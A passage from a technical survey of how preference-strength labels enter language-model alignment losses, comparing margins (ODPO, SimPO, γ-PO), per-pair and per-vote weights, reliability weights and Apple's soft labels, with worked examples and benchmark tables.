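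In the third experiment, GPT-J, with six billion parameters, was trained on pairs of Reddit post summaries that human annotators had rated unequally on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 then compared the two methods' summaries of 100 posts. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the comparisons at five sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. With 100 posts, each figure has a standard error of about five points, so only the 62% is clearly above half. This experiment came closest to using human strength labels, but it gave the weakest evidence for them.

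All three models were small and already old in 2024. In 2026, Khorasani and colleagues reran the experiments on newer models and found that margins alone did little better than DPO.

### Offsets below zero

ODPO is meant to require a gap of at least m, but its offset is based on the logarithm of the score difference, which is negative when the difference is below 1. A score difference of 2 gives an offset of 0.69, a difference of 1 gives zero, and a difference of 0.01 gives −4.6. A pair with a negative offset can have a small loss even if the model slightly favours the wrong response.

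The sentiment scores run from 0 to 2. Text that the classifier labels positive scores 1 plus the probability of that label, and text it labels negative scores 1 minus the probability of that label. Since that probability is at least one half, two texts with the same label differ by at most 0.5, so their offset is −0.69 or lower. Two texts with opposite labels differ by 1 to 2, which gives an offset between 0 and 0.69. If the toxicity scores are probabilities, which never differ by more than 1, no pair in the toxicity experiment had a positive offset.

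The effect on training is easy to calculate. A pair's pull on its gap is σ(m − d), and at the start of DPO d is zero. With m = log s, where s is the score difference, the starting pull is

σ(log s) = s/(1 + s).

A score difference of 0.01 gives a pull of about 0.01, and a difference of 2 gives 0.67, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. Late in training, a margin of m acts like a weight of e^m, so the logarithmic offset acts like a weight equal to the score difference. ODPO with a logarithm therefore mostly weakens the pull of near-ties. In the toxicity experiment, its pull would have been no stronger than DPO's on any pair at any given gap, so its advantage can't have come from requiring larger gaps. It is more likely that near-ties had less influence on the direction of training.

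The comparison between choices of f in the sentiment experiment supports this reading. When the offset was the raw score difference, it was always positive, and models reached a reward of 0.8 only at a KL divergence of about 1. With the logarithmic offset, they reached the same reward at about 0.4. All the versions that Amini and colleagues tried beat DPO, including one that used the difference between the logarithms of the two rewards. Raising α from 0 to 1 with the logarithmic offset generally increased both the reward and the distance from the starting model.

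"Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset" also relates ODPO to softmax-margin training, which penalizes worse mistakes more heavily, but notes that the two are equivalent only when the offset is zero or more. Most of the justification from large-margin theory therefore does not cover the logarithmic version, whose offset can be negative.

### Exceeding a margin is not the same as choosing a label

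The Gumbel derivation is correct, but it gives the probability of a different event from the one the annotator reported. An annotator who ticks "slightly better" reports that A is better by a little. A loss with m = 1 uses the probability that A is better by at least 1, which includes cases where A is better by 5. Unlike the cumulative model, this loss sets no upper limit on the gap.

This also explains why the probabilities in a margin loss don't sum to 1. Suppose "slightly better", "better" and "much better" have margins of 1, 2 and 3, and the true gap is 2 in favour of A. The noisy gap exceeds these margins with probabilities 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. These probabilities sum to 1.50 because every gap above 3 is also above 1 and 2.

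Using the same margin for every pair removes the overlap, but Khorasani and colleagues point out that neither "A is better by more than m" nor "B is better by more than m" covers the case where A and B differ by m or less. They therefore describe margin objectives as surrogates based on exceeding a threshold.

A margin would give a proper likelihood if annotators answered a different question. If a developer fixed a margin m in advance and asked whether A is better than B by at least m, "yes" would have probability σ(d − m) and "no" would have probability σ(m − d). The "no" answers would keep the gap d from growing without limit. Preference datasets contain no such answers, because the annotator picks the strength level and the training program then sets m to match.

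### How a margin changes the fitted gap

A margin can be useful without being a likelihood, as a demand that the developer makes of the model. Its effect on the fitted gap still matters. Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer A and 30% prefer B, and that every vote has the same margin m. The best-fitting gap satisfies

0.7 · σ(m − d) = 0.3 · σ(m + d).

The table gives the solution for four margins, with the pull of a single vote at the start of DPO.

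| Margin | Pull at d = 0 | Best-fitting gap | Share preferring A implied by that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.43 | 81% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2.31 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3.29 | 96% |

The second column shows that a margin does little to distinguish strong preferences from slight ones at first. A pair with a margin of 3 pulls only 1.3 times as hard as a pair with a margin of 1, because the pull can never exceed 1. Once both gaps have reached 3, the pair with the larger margin pulls about four times as hard. Many pairs may never reach that gap in a short run, so a margin can leave much of the strength information unused.

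The last column shows that margins inflate agreement. With m = 1, the model behaves as if 81% of annotators preferred A, when only 70% did. Even a 51–49 split becomes 60–40 at m = 3. Only an exact tie stays at zero. The inflation grows with the margin, so it is largest for pairs with strong labels. It may have contributed to the split in Llama 2's reward scores.

If all ten votes in such a sample are "slightly better", seven for A and three for B, the labels suggest that the responses are close. The cumulative model with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1 estimates a gap of 0.21, compared with 0.85 from the choices alone. A margin of 1 moves the estimate in the wrong direction, to 1.43, because it keeps the lower limit on "slightly better" and drops the upper one.

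### The ten votes with different margins

In the running example, six annotators find A slightly better and four find B much better. With margins of 1 and 3, the average loss is

−0.6 · log σ(d − 1) − 0.4 · log σ(−d − 3),

and the best-fitting gap is 0.40 in favour of A. Without margins it is 0.41, so the strength labels have had almost no effect. The margins raise the pull of both groups. At d = 0, the six votes for A pull with a total of 4.39 and the four for B with 3.81.

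Because the loss is convex, the group with the greater total pull at d = 0 determines which response the model favours. Other choices show how sensitive this result is.

| Margin for "slightly better" | Margin for "much better" | Total pull for A | Total pull for B | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.41 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3.50 | 2.92 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.39 | 3.81 | 0.40 |
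| 0 | log 3 ≈ 1.10 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 3.52 | −0.27 |

The second and third rows use the margins that Llama 2's small and large schedules assign to "slightly better" and "significantly better". The fourth row applies ODPO's logarithm to score differences of 1 and 3, which produces an exact tie. The last row subtracts 1 from both of the third row's margins, which reverses the model's preference. A developer could easily make that change unknowingly by numbering the grades from zero instead of one.

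If "slightly better" has a margin of 1, no margin on "much better" is large enough to put B ahead. The four votes for B can exert a total pull of at most 4, while the six votes for A exert a pull of 4.39 when A and B score equally. A weight can increase a vote's pull without limit, which is one reason to compare margins and weights in matched tests, as Wang and colleagues did.

### A constant margin

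Some methods use margins that have nothing to do with strength labels. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, subtract the same constant γ from every gap. They also replace DPO's implicit reward with

(β/|y|) · log π(y|x),

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. This reward is β times the average log-probability per token, and it needs no reference model.

On Mistral-7B, setting SimPO's constant margin γ to zero lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instructions, from 21.5% to 16.8%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard from 16.6% to 11.7%. When training started from the instruction-tuned Mistral, the drops were only 1.2 and 0.5 points. So a margin can help in some settings even if it carries no information about strength. A test of whether strength labels improve on this would have to compare margins that vary with strength to a constant margin of similar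 average size.

Amini and colleagues make a partial comparison of this kind in their sentiment experiment. SLiC-HF, an earlier method with a constant margin of 1, earned slightly lower rewards than DPO at all three data sizes. But SLiC-HF also uses a hinge loss and has no reference model in its reward gap, so its results do not isolate the effect of a varying margin.

Meng and colleagues tried several values of the margin γ. Larger values made the model rank more held-out pairs correctly, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate first rose and then fell. Larger values also lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses. A loss on pairs constrains only the difference between two responses, so a model can meet a large margin by making both less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. These results are a good reason to judge a margin by more than ranking accuracy,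 which is the only measure used in the Llama 2 comparison.

The SimPO paper compares γ to the "home advantage" in Bradley-Terry models of sport, where a team gets a bonus for playing at home. The home team is known before the match, but SimPO gives the bonus to the rejected response, which is known only after the annotator chooses. γ is therefore a requirement on the model, not part of a probability model of the annotator's choice.

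### Margins from the model's own gaps

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces γ-PO, which gives each pair a margin m based on its current reward gap d. The margins are set to minimize the average of −log σ(d − m) plus a penalty for unequal margins. Lowering a margin reduces the loss most where the gap is small or negative, so those pairs get smaller margins than pairs with large gaps. The penalty keeps the margins within a moderate range.

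γ-PO sets a small margin when the model's reward gap between two responses is small, because a small gap may indicate an unreliable label. If an annotator says "much better" but the model still scores the two responses about equally, a margin based on strength is large and the γ-PO margin is small. The small margin protects the model from a mistaken label, but it also weakens the effect of a correct label when the model has the most to learn from it.

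In experiments on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, γ-PO outperformed SimPO. The average of two AlpacaEval 2 win rates and one Arena-Hard win rate rose from 44.1 to 47.1 with Llama 3, from 26.9 to 29.0 with Mistral, from 63.6 to 66.6 with Gemma 2 and from 40.2 to 46.0 with Qwen 2.5. It is less clear whether the method works by discounting wrong labels. If it does, its advantage should grow with the number of wrong labels, but on Mistral the gain over SimPO was 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 with 10% of them reversed and 1.6 with 20% reversed.

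Sun and colleagues also argue that a smaller margin is equivalent to softening a pair's label, but the two are only loosely similar, in that both reduce the influence of a doubtful pair. Their formula finds the amount of softening that makes the two losses equal in value, which does not make their gradients equal. If the model already ranks the pair correctly, lowering the margin in the formula gives a negative amount of softening.

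*AlphaDPO* (2024) also adjusts the margin for each pair. It adds a term to SimPO's constant that depends on how far the trained model has moved from the reference model on that pair. The paper shows that, apart from γ, SimPO is DPO with a uniform reference model. A uniform model gives every token the same probability, so its average log-probability is the same for both responses and cancels. SimPO's gaps therefore start at the model's existing difference in average log-probability, multiplied by β, rather than at zero.

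Both methods work without graded labels, but they don't measure what an annotator thinks of a pair. Chittepu and colleagues instead derive margins from judgments about which of two preferences is stronger.

### What a margin of 1 demands

In a reward model, a margin of 1 is a difference of 1 in log-odds. In DPO the same number can mean almost anything, because d is β times a change in log-probabilities. For d to exceed m, training must multiply the preferred response's probability, relative to the rejected one's, by more than

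e^(m/β).

With m = 1, this factor is about 7.4 at β = 0.5, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 10^43 at β = 0.01. The inflated gaps grow in the same way. At β = 0.1, the 70–30 vote gives a factor of about 4,800 without a margin and about 1.6 million with a margin of 1.

Kruzhilov shows that DPO's β equals the weight of the KL penalty divided by the noise scale of the annotators' judgments. A margin inside the logistic function is therefore measured in units of annotator noise. If a developer halves β to let the model move further from its reference, meeting the same margin requires twice the change in log-probability, even though the annotators' labels haven't changed.

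Lowering β also makes the margin harder to reach, because it weakens the gradient toward it. At the start of training, a pair's gradient with respect to the log-probabilities has size β · σ(m), compared with β/2 in ordinary DPO. Kruzhilov found that at a fixed learning rate, models trained with a very small β hardly left the reference model. A margin could at most double that weak gradient, but at β = 0.0005, the smallest value in one of his experiments, a margin of 1 would require the log of the relative probability to change by 2,000.

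ODPO's sentiment experiment varied β from 0.1 to 5 with α fixed at 1. A score difference of 2 then gives an offset of 0.69. Meeting that offset requires raising the odds of the preferred response over the dispreferred one, relative to the reference model, by a factor of about 1,000 when β is 0.1 but only 1.15 when β is 5. The comparison with DPO therefore covers a wide range of required factors, and an offset that works at one β may be far too large or too small at another. Keeping the required factor constant would mean making α proportional to β.

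The same label also requires a much larger change per token in a short response than in a long one, because DPO sums log-probabilities over all the tokens of a response. At β = 0.1 and m = 1, the required change is 10. If it all comes from the preferred response, that is 0.5 per token for a response of 20 tokens and 0.02 per token for one of 500.

SimPO avoids this by averaging over tokens, so its margin applies per token. The loss still pushes at half its maximum strength when the preferred response's average log-probability leads by γ/β, and the push fades only gradually beyond that lead. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), a paper on confident errors in language models, incorrectly describes the push as stopping there. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. Across those ranges, a lead of γ/β means that the preferred response's typical probability per token is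 between 1.2 and 2.1 times the rejected response's. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the ratio is 1.65, so if both responses have 200 tokens, the preferred one is e^100 times as probable as the other. DPO's margin of 1 at β = 0.1 corresponds to a factor of only e^10, measured relative to the reference model.

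## Using strength as a weight on the pair

The gap that a margin requires between the two responses depends on β. A weight sets no target for the gap because it only multiplies the loss. At any given gap, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is three times as large for a pair with weight 3 as for a pair with weight 1, whatever the value of β. Whether weighting changes the trained model's preferences depends mainly on whether the weight applies to the whole pair or to each vote.

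### Counting strong pairs more than once

For reward models trained on HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled Bradley-Terry loss,

−w · log σ(d),

where w is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". One way to read it is as repeated sampling. A pair with weight 3 contributes as much to the average loss as three copies of the same pair with weight 1.

Only the ratios between the weights matter much. Training used AdamW, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so weights of 2, 4 and 6 would have had almost the same effect as 1, 2 and 3. The weights mainly shift influence between grades. About 43% of HelpSteer2 pairs with a nonzero label are "slightly better", but these pairs carry only 20–27% of the total weight.

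The table compares how hard a single "much better" pair pulls on its gap under three losses.

| Current gap | Plain | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The weight acts most on strong pairs that the model ranks wrongly, while the margin continues to act on pairs that it already ranks correctly. Wang and colleagues worry that the margin's high loss on a correct prediction could drive the model away from that prediction. At a gap of 1, the margin loss on a "much better" pair is 2.13, while the weighted loss is only 0.94. But the two losses have nearly equal gradients at that gap, and training on either one widens it. A margin could do harm only indirectly, by continuing to train the model on pairs that no longer need it.

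### When a weight changes the answer

Suppose several people judge a pair and all their votes carry the same weight w. The average loss is then w times the plain loss, so its minimum is in the same place. A 70–30 split gives a best-fitting gap of 0.85 at any weight, whereas a margin of 1 moves it to 1.43. A model flexible enough to fit every pair separately would therefore end up with the same gaps as under plain Bradley-Terry.

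Real models share parameters between pairs, so the weights determine which pairs they fit first. Suppose a crude reward model can detect only which response is longer. In 60 pairs the longer response is slightly better, and in 40 pairs the shorter one is much better because the longer one contains a factual error. The model has to apply the same length preference to all 100 pairs. Without weights, it learns to prefer longer responses. If the slight preferences have a weight of 1 and the strong ones a weight of 3, the totals are 60 and 120, and the model learns to prefer shorter responses, which gets the 60 slight preferences wrong and the 40 strong ones right. A model that could also detect the errors would get both groups right, and the weights would matter much less. This is also why the effect of weights tends to fade in long training runs.

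If each vote carries its own weight, the best-fitting gap changes even for a perfectly flexible model. Let W_A be the total weight of the votes for A and W_B the total for B. The loss is

−W_A · log σ(d) − W_B · log σ(−d),

and its slope is zero when W_A · σ(−d) = W_B · σ(d), which gives

d = ln(W_A / W_B).

In the ten-vote example, weights of 1 and 3 give totals of 6 for A and 12 for B, so the best-fitting gap is ln(6/12), or about −0.69, which puts the strong minority's choice, B, ahead. In DPO with β = 0.1, this gap multiplies the reference model's odds of B over A by about 1,000. By contrast, using 1 and 3 as margins left A ahead by 0.40.

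HelpSteer2 reduces the votes on a pair to one label before training, so it does not weight them in this way. If five annotators split in the same proportions, three for "A slightly better" and two for "B much better", the label would come from the three mild votes because they are the three most similar scores. The pair would enter training as "A slightly better" with a weight of 1, and the two strong votes for B would be dropped.

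### Should the strong minority win?

The best argument for letting B win is that choosing the wrong response does more harm when the difference is large. If it does three times as much harm, siding with B's four supporters does half as much harm in total as siding with A's six. For example, if B's supporters checked a date and A's compared the formatting, the four may well deserve to outvote the six.

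B can also win if strength expresses only confidence. Suppose that one response really is better, that "slightly better" votes are right 65% of the time and "much better" votes 90%, and that people err independently. Each mild vote then adds ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, to the log-odds for A, and each strong vote adds 2.20 for B. A's six mild votes total 3.7, and B's four strong votes total 8.8. B would stay ahead as long as strong votes were right more than 72% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, because a large difference is easier to see, but they give no error rates by grade. The calculation fails if the four strong voters share one misconception, because their votes then amount to little more than a single vote.

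There are several arguments against weighting by strength. An annotator who ticks "much better" freely gets three times the influence of a cautious colleague, and annotators who know about the weights have a reason to exaggerate. A mistaken strong vote does three times the damage of a mistaken mild one. The fitted gap also stops predicting choices. A gap of −0.69 implies that a third of people prefer A, but 60% of these annotators do. Finally, the outcome depends on how many mild votes a strong vote is worth, and the annotators never gave that number. The two sides tie at 1.5, so the result would favour A if the developer chose weights of 1 and 1.4.

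On balance, weighting by vote is easiest to defend when the guidelines tie the top grade to a fault that raters can check. When they are judging humour or politics, it lets four people with strong preferences overrule six with mild ones, and developers should have a better reason to allow that than how the rating scale is numbered.

### Matched tests of margins and weights

Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on the same HelpSteer2 pairs with each of the three losses. Some runs started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and others from a regression model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench.

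| Loss | From the instruction-tuned model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin of 1, 2 or 3 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Weight of 1, 2 or 3 | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The weighted loss scored highest both times and was the only loss to improve on the regression model, which scored 93.0 before any training on pairs. Wang and colleagues infer that weighting the loss is the most effective way to use the strength labels.

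The lead is small when counted in test items. In the first column, the weighted loss beat the plain loss by 3.2 points on the harder chat questions (roughly 15 pairs) and 2.7 points on safety (roughly 20 pairs), but trailed it by 1.9 points on reasoning. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each loss, which makes the comparison fairer, but the plain loss did best at the highest of the three rates they tried, so it might have improved further at a higher one. They also used RewardBench scores to choose among up to four checkpoints per run. When they retrained their weighted model without the few prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. That 0.4-point drop could reflect the overlap or ordinary variation between runs, and it is more than half of the weighted loss's lead over the margin loss.

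Afsharrad and colleagues' tests on smaller models were less favourable to weights, which beat margins on RewardBench but lost to them on RM-Bench.

For DPO, the three losses practically tied:

| DPO loss | MT-Bench (1–10) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Margin | 8.58 | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Weight | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that weighted DPO performs best, but the AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 1.7 points, the Arena-Hard scores have confidence intervals of roughly 3 points either way, and they used MT-Bench to help select the checkpoints. The comparison also does little to distinguish the effect of a margin from that of a weight. Both the margin run and the weighted run used β = 0.001, so a change of 100 in the log of the relative probability moves the gap by only 0.1. If gaps stay that close to zero,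 margins of 1, 2 and 3 behave like constant weights in the ratio 0.73 to 0.88 to 0.95, which differ little between grades.

### Weights and margins for errors in video captions

A 2026 study of video captioning combined the two methods and tested each one separately. Yanan Wang, Tingsong Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences: Graded Preference Optimization for Limb-Motion Captioning*, trained vision-language models to describe which person in a video moves which limb, including across camera cuts. (The paper shares its main title with Afsharrad and colleagues' work but is unrelated.)

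The strength grades in this study come from the way the researchers built the pairs, not from annotators. They took 125,000 captions verified by experts and introduced one type of error into one shot of each, with a fixed severity s:

- 0.5 for leaving out "left" or "right", or for slightly altering part of an action
- 1 for omitting a movement
- 1.5 for swapping left and right
- 2 for inventing an action

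The loss on a pair is

−(1 + 0.1s) · log σ(d − 0.2s),

with β = 0.1. Every run, including plain DPO, also had a term that raises the probability of the correct caption. The researchers scored the models on 660 video sequences, using a scale from −100 to 100 that gives nothing for an omission and deducts points for false claims. The scores are averages over three random seeds.

| Model | Plain DPO | Weight only | Margin only | Both |
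|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.04 | 12.29 | 13.20 | 14.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.66 | 19.93 | 20.07 | 23.06 |
| LLaVA-2-8B | 22.69 | 23.77 | 24.55 | 25.40 |

The margin alone beat the weight alone on all three models, the reverse of the RewardBench result, and using both together did best. The weight's gains on the two Qwen models, 0.25 and 0.27, are no larger than the typical variation between seeds. On Qwen2.5-7B, the weight also slightly lowered a separate score for describing consecutive actions.

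Severity probably doesn't explain these gains, because the formula barely uses it. The weights run only from 1.05 to 1.2, so the worst error counts 14% more than the mildest. The margins run from 0.1 to 0.4, which changes the pull by 14% at the start of training and never by more than 35%. Yanan Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the severity grades from that of the overall size of the weights and margins. Giving every pair the average weight and margin would have separated the two.

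The largest gain, on Qwen3-8B, is also the hardest to explain. The weight alone added 0.27 points and the margin alone added 0.41, but together they added 3.40. About 2.1 of those points came from questions about posture and limbs at rest, on which each component alone did worse than plain DPO. Nothing in the loss explains why combining them should raise the score on these questions.

### Selecting pairs by the size of the gap

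Selection is weighting with weights of 0 and 1. Meta used it when it trained Llama 3 only on pairs in the top two levels of preference strength. Selecting individual votes can change the result drastically. In the running example, dropping the six "slightly better" votes leaves four votes for B and none for A, so no finite gap fits best.

Studies from 2025 seem to give opposite advice about which pairs to keep. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that label errors shrink a model's fitted gaps toward zero, and that keeping only pairs with large gaps offsets this, partly because such pairs are less likely to be mislabelled. The objective in *HPS* (2025) instead concentrates on the hardest rejected response to each prompt, the one whose reward is closest to that of the preferred response.

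Deng and colleagues tested both ideas on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with quality scores, and on a variant with responses from Llama 3. They trained two eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on subsets of 6,000 pairs, about a tenth of the data. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training pairs | UltraFeedback, base model | UltraFeedback, instruction-tuned | Llama variant, base model | Llama variant, instruction-tuned |
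|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 12.3% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| 10% with the most similar responses | 13.9% | 28.2% | 11.1% | 35.0% |
| 10% with the largest reward-model gaps | 16.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 35.1% |
| 10% chosen by combining two kinds of gap | 19.5% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| All pairs | 17.3% | 28.6% | 19.9% | 32.3% |

The combined method beat training on the full dataset every time. Selecting pairs by large reward-model gaps alone did so only on the Llama variant, and on UltraFeedback it did worse than selecting pairs with similar responses for the instruction-tuned model. The benefit of selecting for large gaps therefore depends on the data and the starting model, even within one study.

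One reason for the conflicting advice is that researchers use "gap" for different quantities. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, distinguish the gap a reward model assigns to a pair from the implicit gap of the language model about to be trained. A large reward-model gap suggests that the pair has something clear to teach, and a small implicit gap suggests that the language model has yet to learn it. Selecting for the first and selecting for the second are compatible, so they subtract one from the other:

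|reward-model gap| − |implicit gap|.

DPO's implicit reward gaps all start at zero, so the method uses SimPO's reward instead. For two models, keeping the highest-scoring 40% of pairs beat keeping a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard.

The formula uses absolute values deliberately. In one of the researchers' examples, the reward model preferred the wrong answer by 6.2 while the language model preferred the right one by 5.5. Without absolute values, this pair would score 11.7, nearly seven times the average. With them, it scores 0.7 and is discarded. But the same rule also discards pairs on which the reward model is right and the language model is badly wrong, from which the language model could learn the most.

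Deng and colleagues also use an implicit gap, but they keep pairs where it is large. They compute it from a separate three-billion-parameter model that they first train on 2,000 preference pairs. Their gap provides a separate check on the label, whereas Huang and colleagues measure what the model in training can already do. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticizes selection methods more generally for treating a pair's value as a property of the data alone, regardless of the model being trained.

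Wrong labels are another reason for the disagreement. According to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), 20–30% of pairs in popular datasets have a rejected response that scores at least as high as the preferred one. In a smaller experiment, Deng and colleagues trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs chosen by how strongly a reward model agreed with the label. The win rate was 91% for pairs with the strongest agreement, 73% for pairs with gaps near zero and 26% for pairs with the strongest disagreement, compared with 83% for random pairs. Part of the benefit of selecting large gaps therefore comes from removing wrong labels, so the benefit would be smaller on a dataset with reliable labels.

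Whether a weighting rule helps or hurts can also depend on the spread of gaps in the dataset. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reduces the influence of pairs whose gap under the current model exceeds a cutoff. On a dataset with mostly small gaps, a cutoff at the 99.9th percentile sharply lowered performance and produced repetitive text. A cutoff as low as the 95th percentile weakened the results on a dataset with large gaps.

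Sometimes the threshold matters little. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) raised the minimum difference in rubric scores from 1 to 5, which cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0% and was highest at a threshold of 3. Raising the threshold also reduced the number of training steps and changed the mix of responses, so opposing effects may have cancelled out. The sweep had no run on unfiltered data.

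The preferred response in a pair can be poor even when the gap is large, because the rejected response may be much worse. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) therefore selects pairs by the quality of the preferred response. Before each pass through the data, the language model answers every prompt, and a reward model compares its answer with the preferred response. If the model's answer scores higher, the method drops the pair, because training on it would make a worse answer more likely. A filter based on strength labels would keep such a pair if the rejected response were much worse than the preferred one.

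All of these selection experiments took their gaps from reward models, rubric scores or the language models themselves, not from people's strength labels, so the results support Meta's choice only indirectly. Under HelpSteer2's guidelines, dropping slight preferences also removes most of the evidence about taste and minor points of clarity, and a benchmark may not detect that loss.

### Weights for unreliable labels

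A weight can also express how far a developer trusts a label. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a reliability q between 0 and 1, and model the probability of the observed label as

q · σ(d) + (1 − q) · σ(−d),

where d is positive when the model agrees with the label. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. At q = 1 it is the DPO loss. At q = 1/2 the label has no effect, and at q = 0 the loss treats the label as reversed. At the start of training the pull is simply q − 1/2.

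A strength weight multiplies the logarithm from outside, so it can reduce a label's influence to zero but never reverse the label. Strength and reliability weights differ most when the model strongly contradicts a label. At a gap of −5, a "much better" pair with a strength weight of 3 pulls with a force of 2.98, while a pair with a reliability of 0.8 pulls with a force of only 0.02, because the label is then far more likely to be mistaken than correct.

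Luo and colleagues learn the reliabilities during training. A first DPO run supplies initial gaps. A penalty then keeps q at exactly 1 for every label that matches the model's preference or conflicts with it only mildly, while labels that conflict with it strongly get a lower q. If the ten votes entered as separate comparisons, the first run would favour A, and the method could only reduce the influence of B's supporters. If someone answered "much better" because they had noticed an error that everyone else missed, the method would treat that label as noise.

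They also prove a limit on how well any such method can tell whether a single label is reversed. If a label is equally likely to be correct or reversed, even an ideal test that knows the true gap d is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. Reversed labels on close pairs are therefore mostly undetectable without asking more people.

In their language-model experiment, Luo and colleagues reversed a share of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on the original labels. PLC-DPO is an earlier method that mixes each pair's loss with the reversed pair's loss.

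| Labels reversed | DPO | PLC-DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

Reliability weights clearly protected the model from reversed labels, but probably not by identifying them. At most half of the labels the method flagged were actually reversed, and PLC-DPO did equally well even though it spread its corrections almost at random over reversed and correct labels. Both methods also beat DPO when the researchers had reversed no labels. Some of the gain may come from fitting contradicted pairs less aggressively, whether or not their labels are wrong.

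Because confidence and the size of a difference can come apart, a loss could include both a strength weight and a reliability,

−w · log[q · σ(d) + (1 − q) · σ(−d)],

with w for the cost of a mistake and q for trust in the label. With a single "much better" per pair, though, a developer has no independent evidence for the two numbers. Repeated judgments of the same pair would help to estimate q, and guidelines that define each grade by its consequences would help to set w.

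## Using strength as a target for the model to match

Some objectives give each pair a target, which can be a probability or a number on the same scale as the reward gap. Their loss rises again once the gap passes the target, whereas a margin or a weight puts no upper limit on the gap.

### Soft labels

The soft-label loss is the cross-entropy between the label p and the model's prediction σ(d):

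−p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d),

where d is positive when the model agrees with the annotator. The pull on the gap is p − σ(d). It reaches zero at d = ln[p/(1 − p)] and is negative beyond that point.

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Apple used this loss to train a reward model. Apple's annotators chose the response they preferred and rated the strength of that preference on four levels, much as Meta's did.

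| Rating | Soft label | Target gap | Pull at d = 0 | Pull at d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.45 | −0.003 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.15 | −0.30 |

At the start of training, the strongest rating produces a gradient three times as large as the weakest. Apple set the four probabilities by hand, and the choice matters most near 1. Raising the top label from 0.95 to 0.99 would raise its target gap from 2.94 to 4.60, whereas raising the bottom label from 0.65 to 0.69 would raise its target gap only from 0.62 to 0.80. In DPO at β = 0.1, the loss for a soft label of 0.75 is lowest when training has multiplied the probability of the preferred response, relative to the rejected one, by 3^10, or about 59,000.

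Apple reports that soft labels worked better than Llama 2's margin loss but gives no figures. Its reward model also learned to predict separate grades for truthfulness, harmlessness, verbosity and instruction following, an approach Apple kept in its next report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). Other evidence is less favourable to soft labels, which had the lowest average accuracy of the six losses that Afsharrad and colleagues compared. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that soft labels reduced the learning of wrong and ambiguous preferences but did not help a reward model tell similar responses apart, whereas adding a margin helped slightly.

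For the ten votes, take 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "much better". A strong vote for B is then a label of 0.05 for A, and the mean target for A is

0.6 · 0.75 + 0.4 · 0.05 = 0.47.

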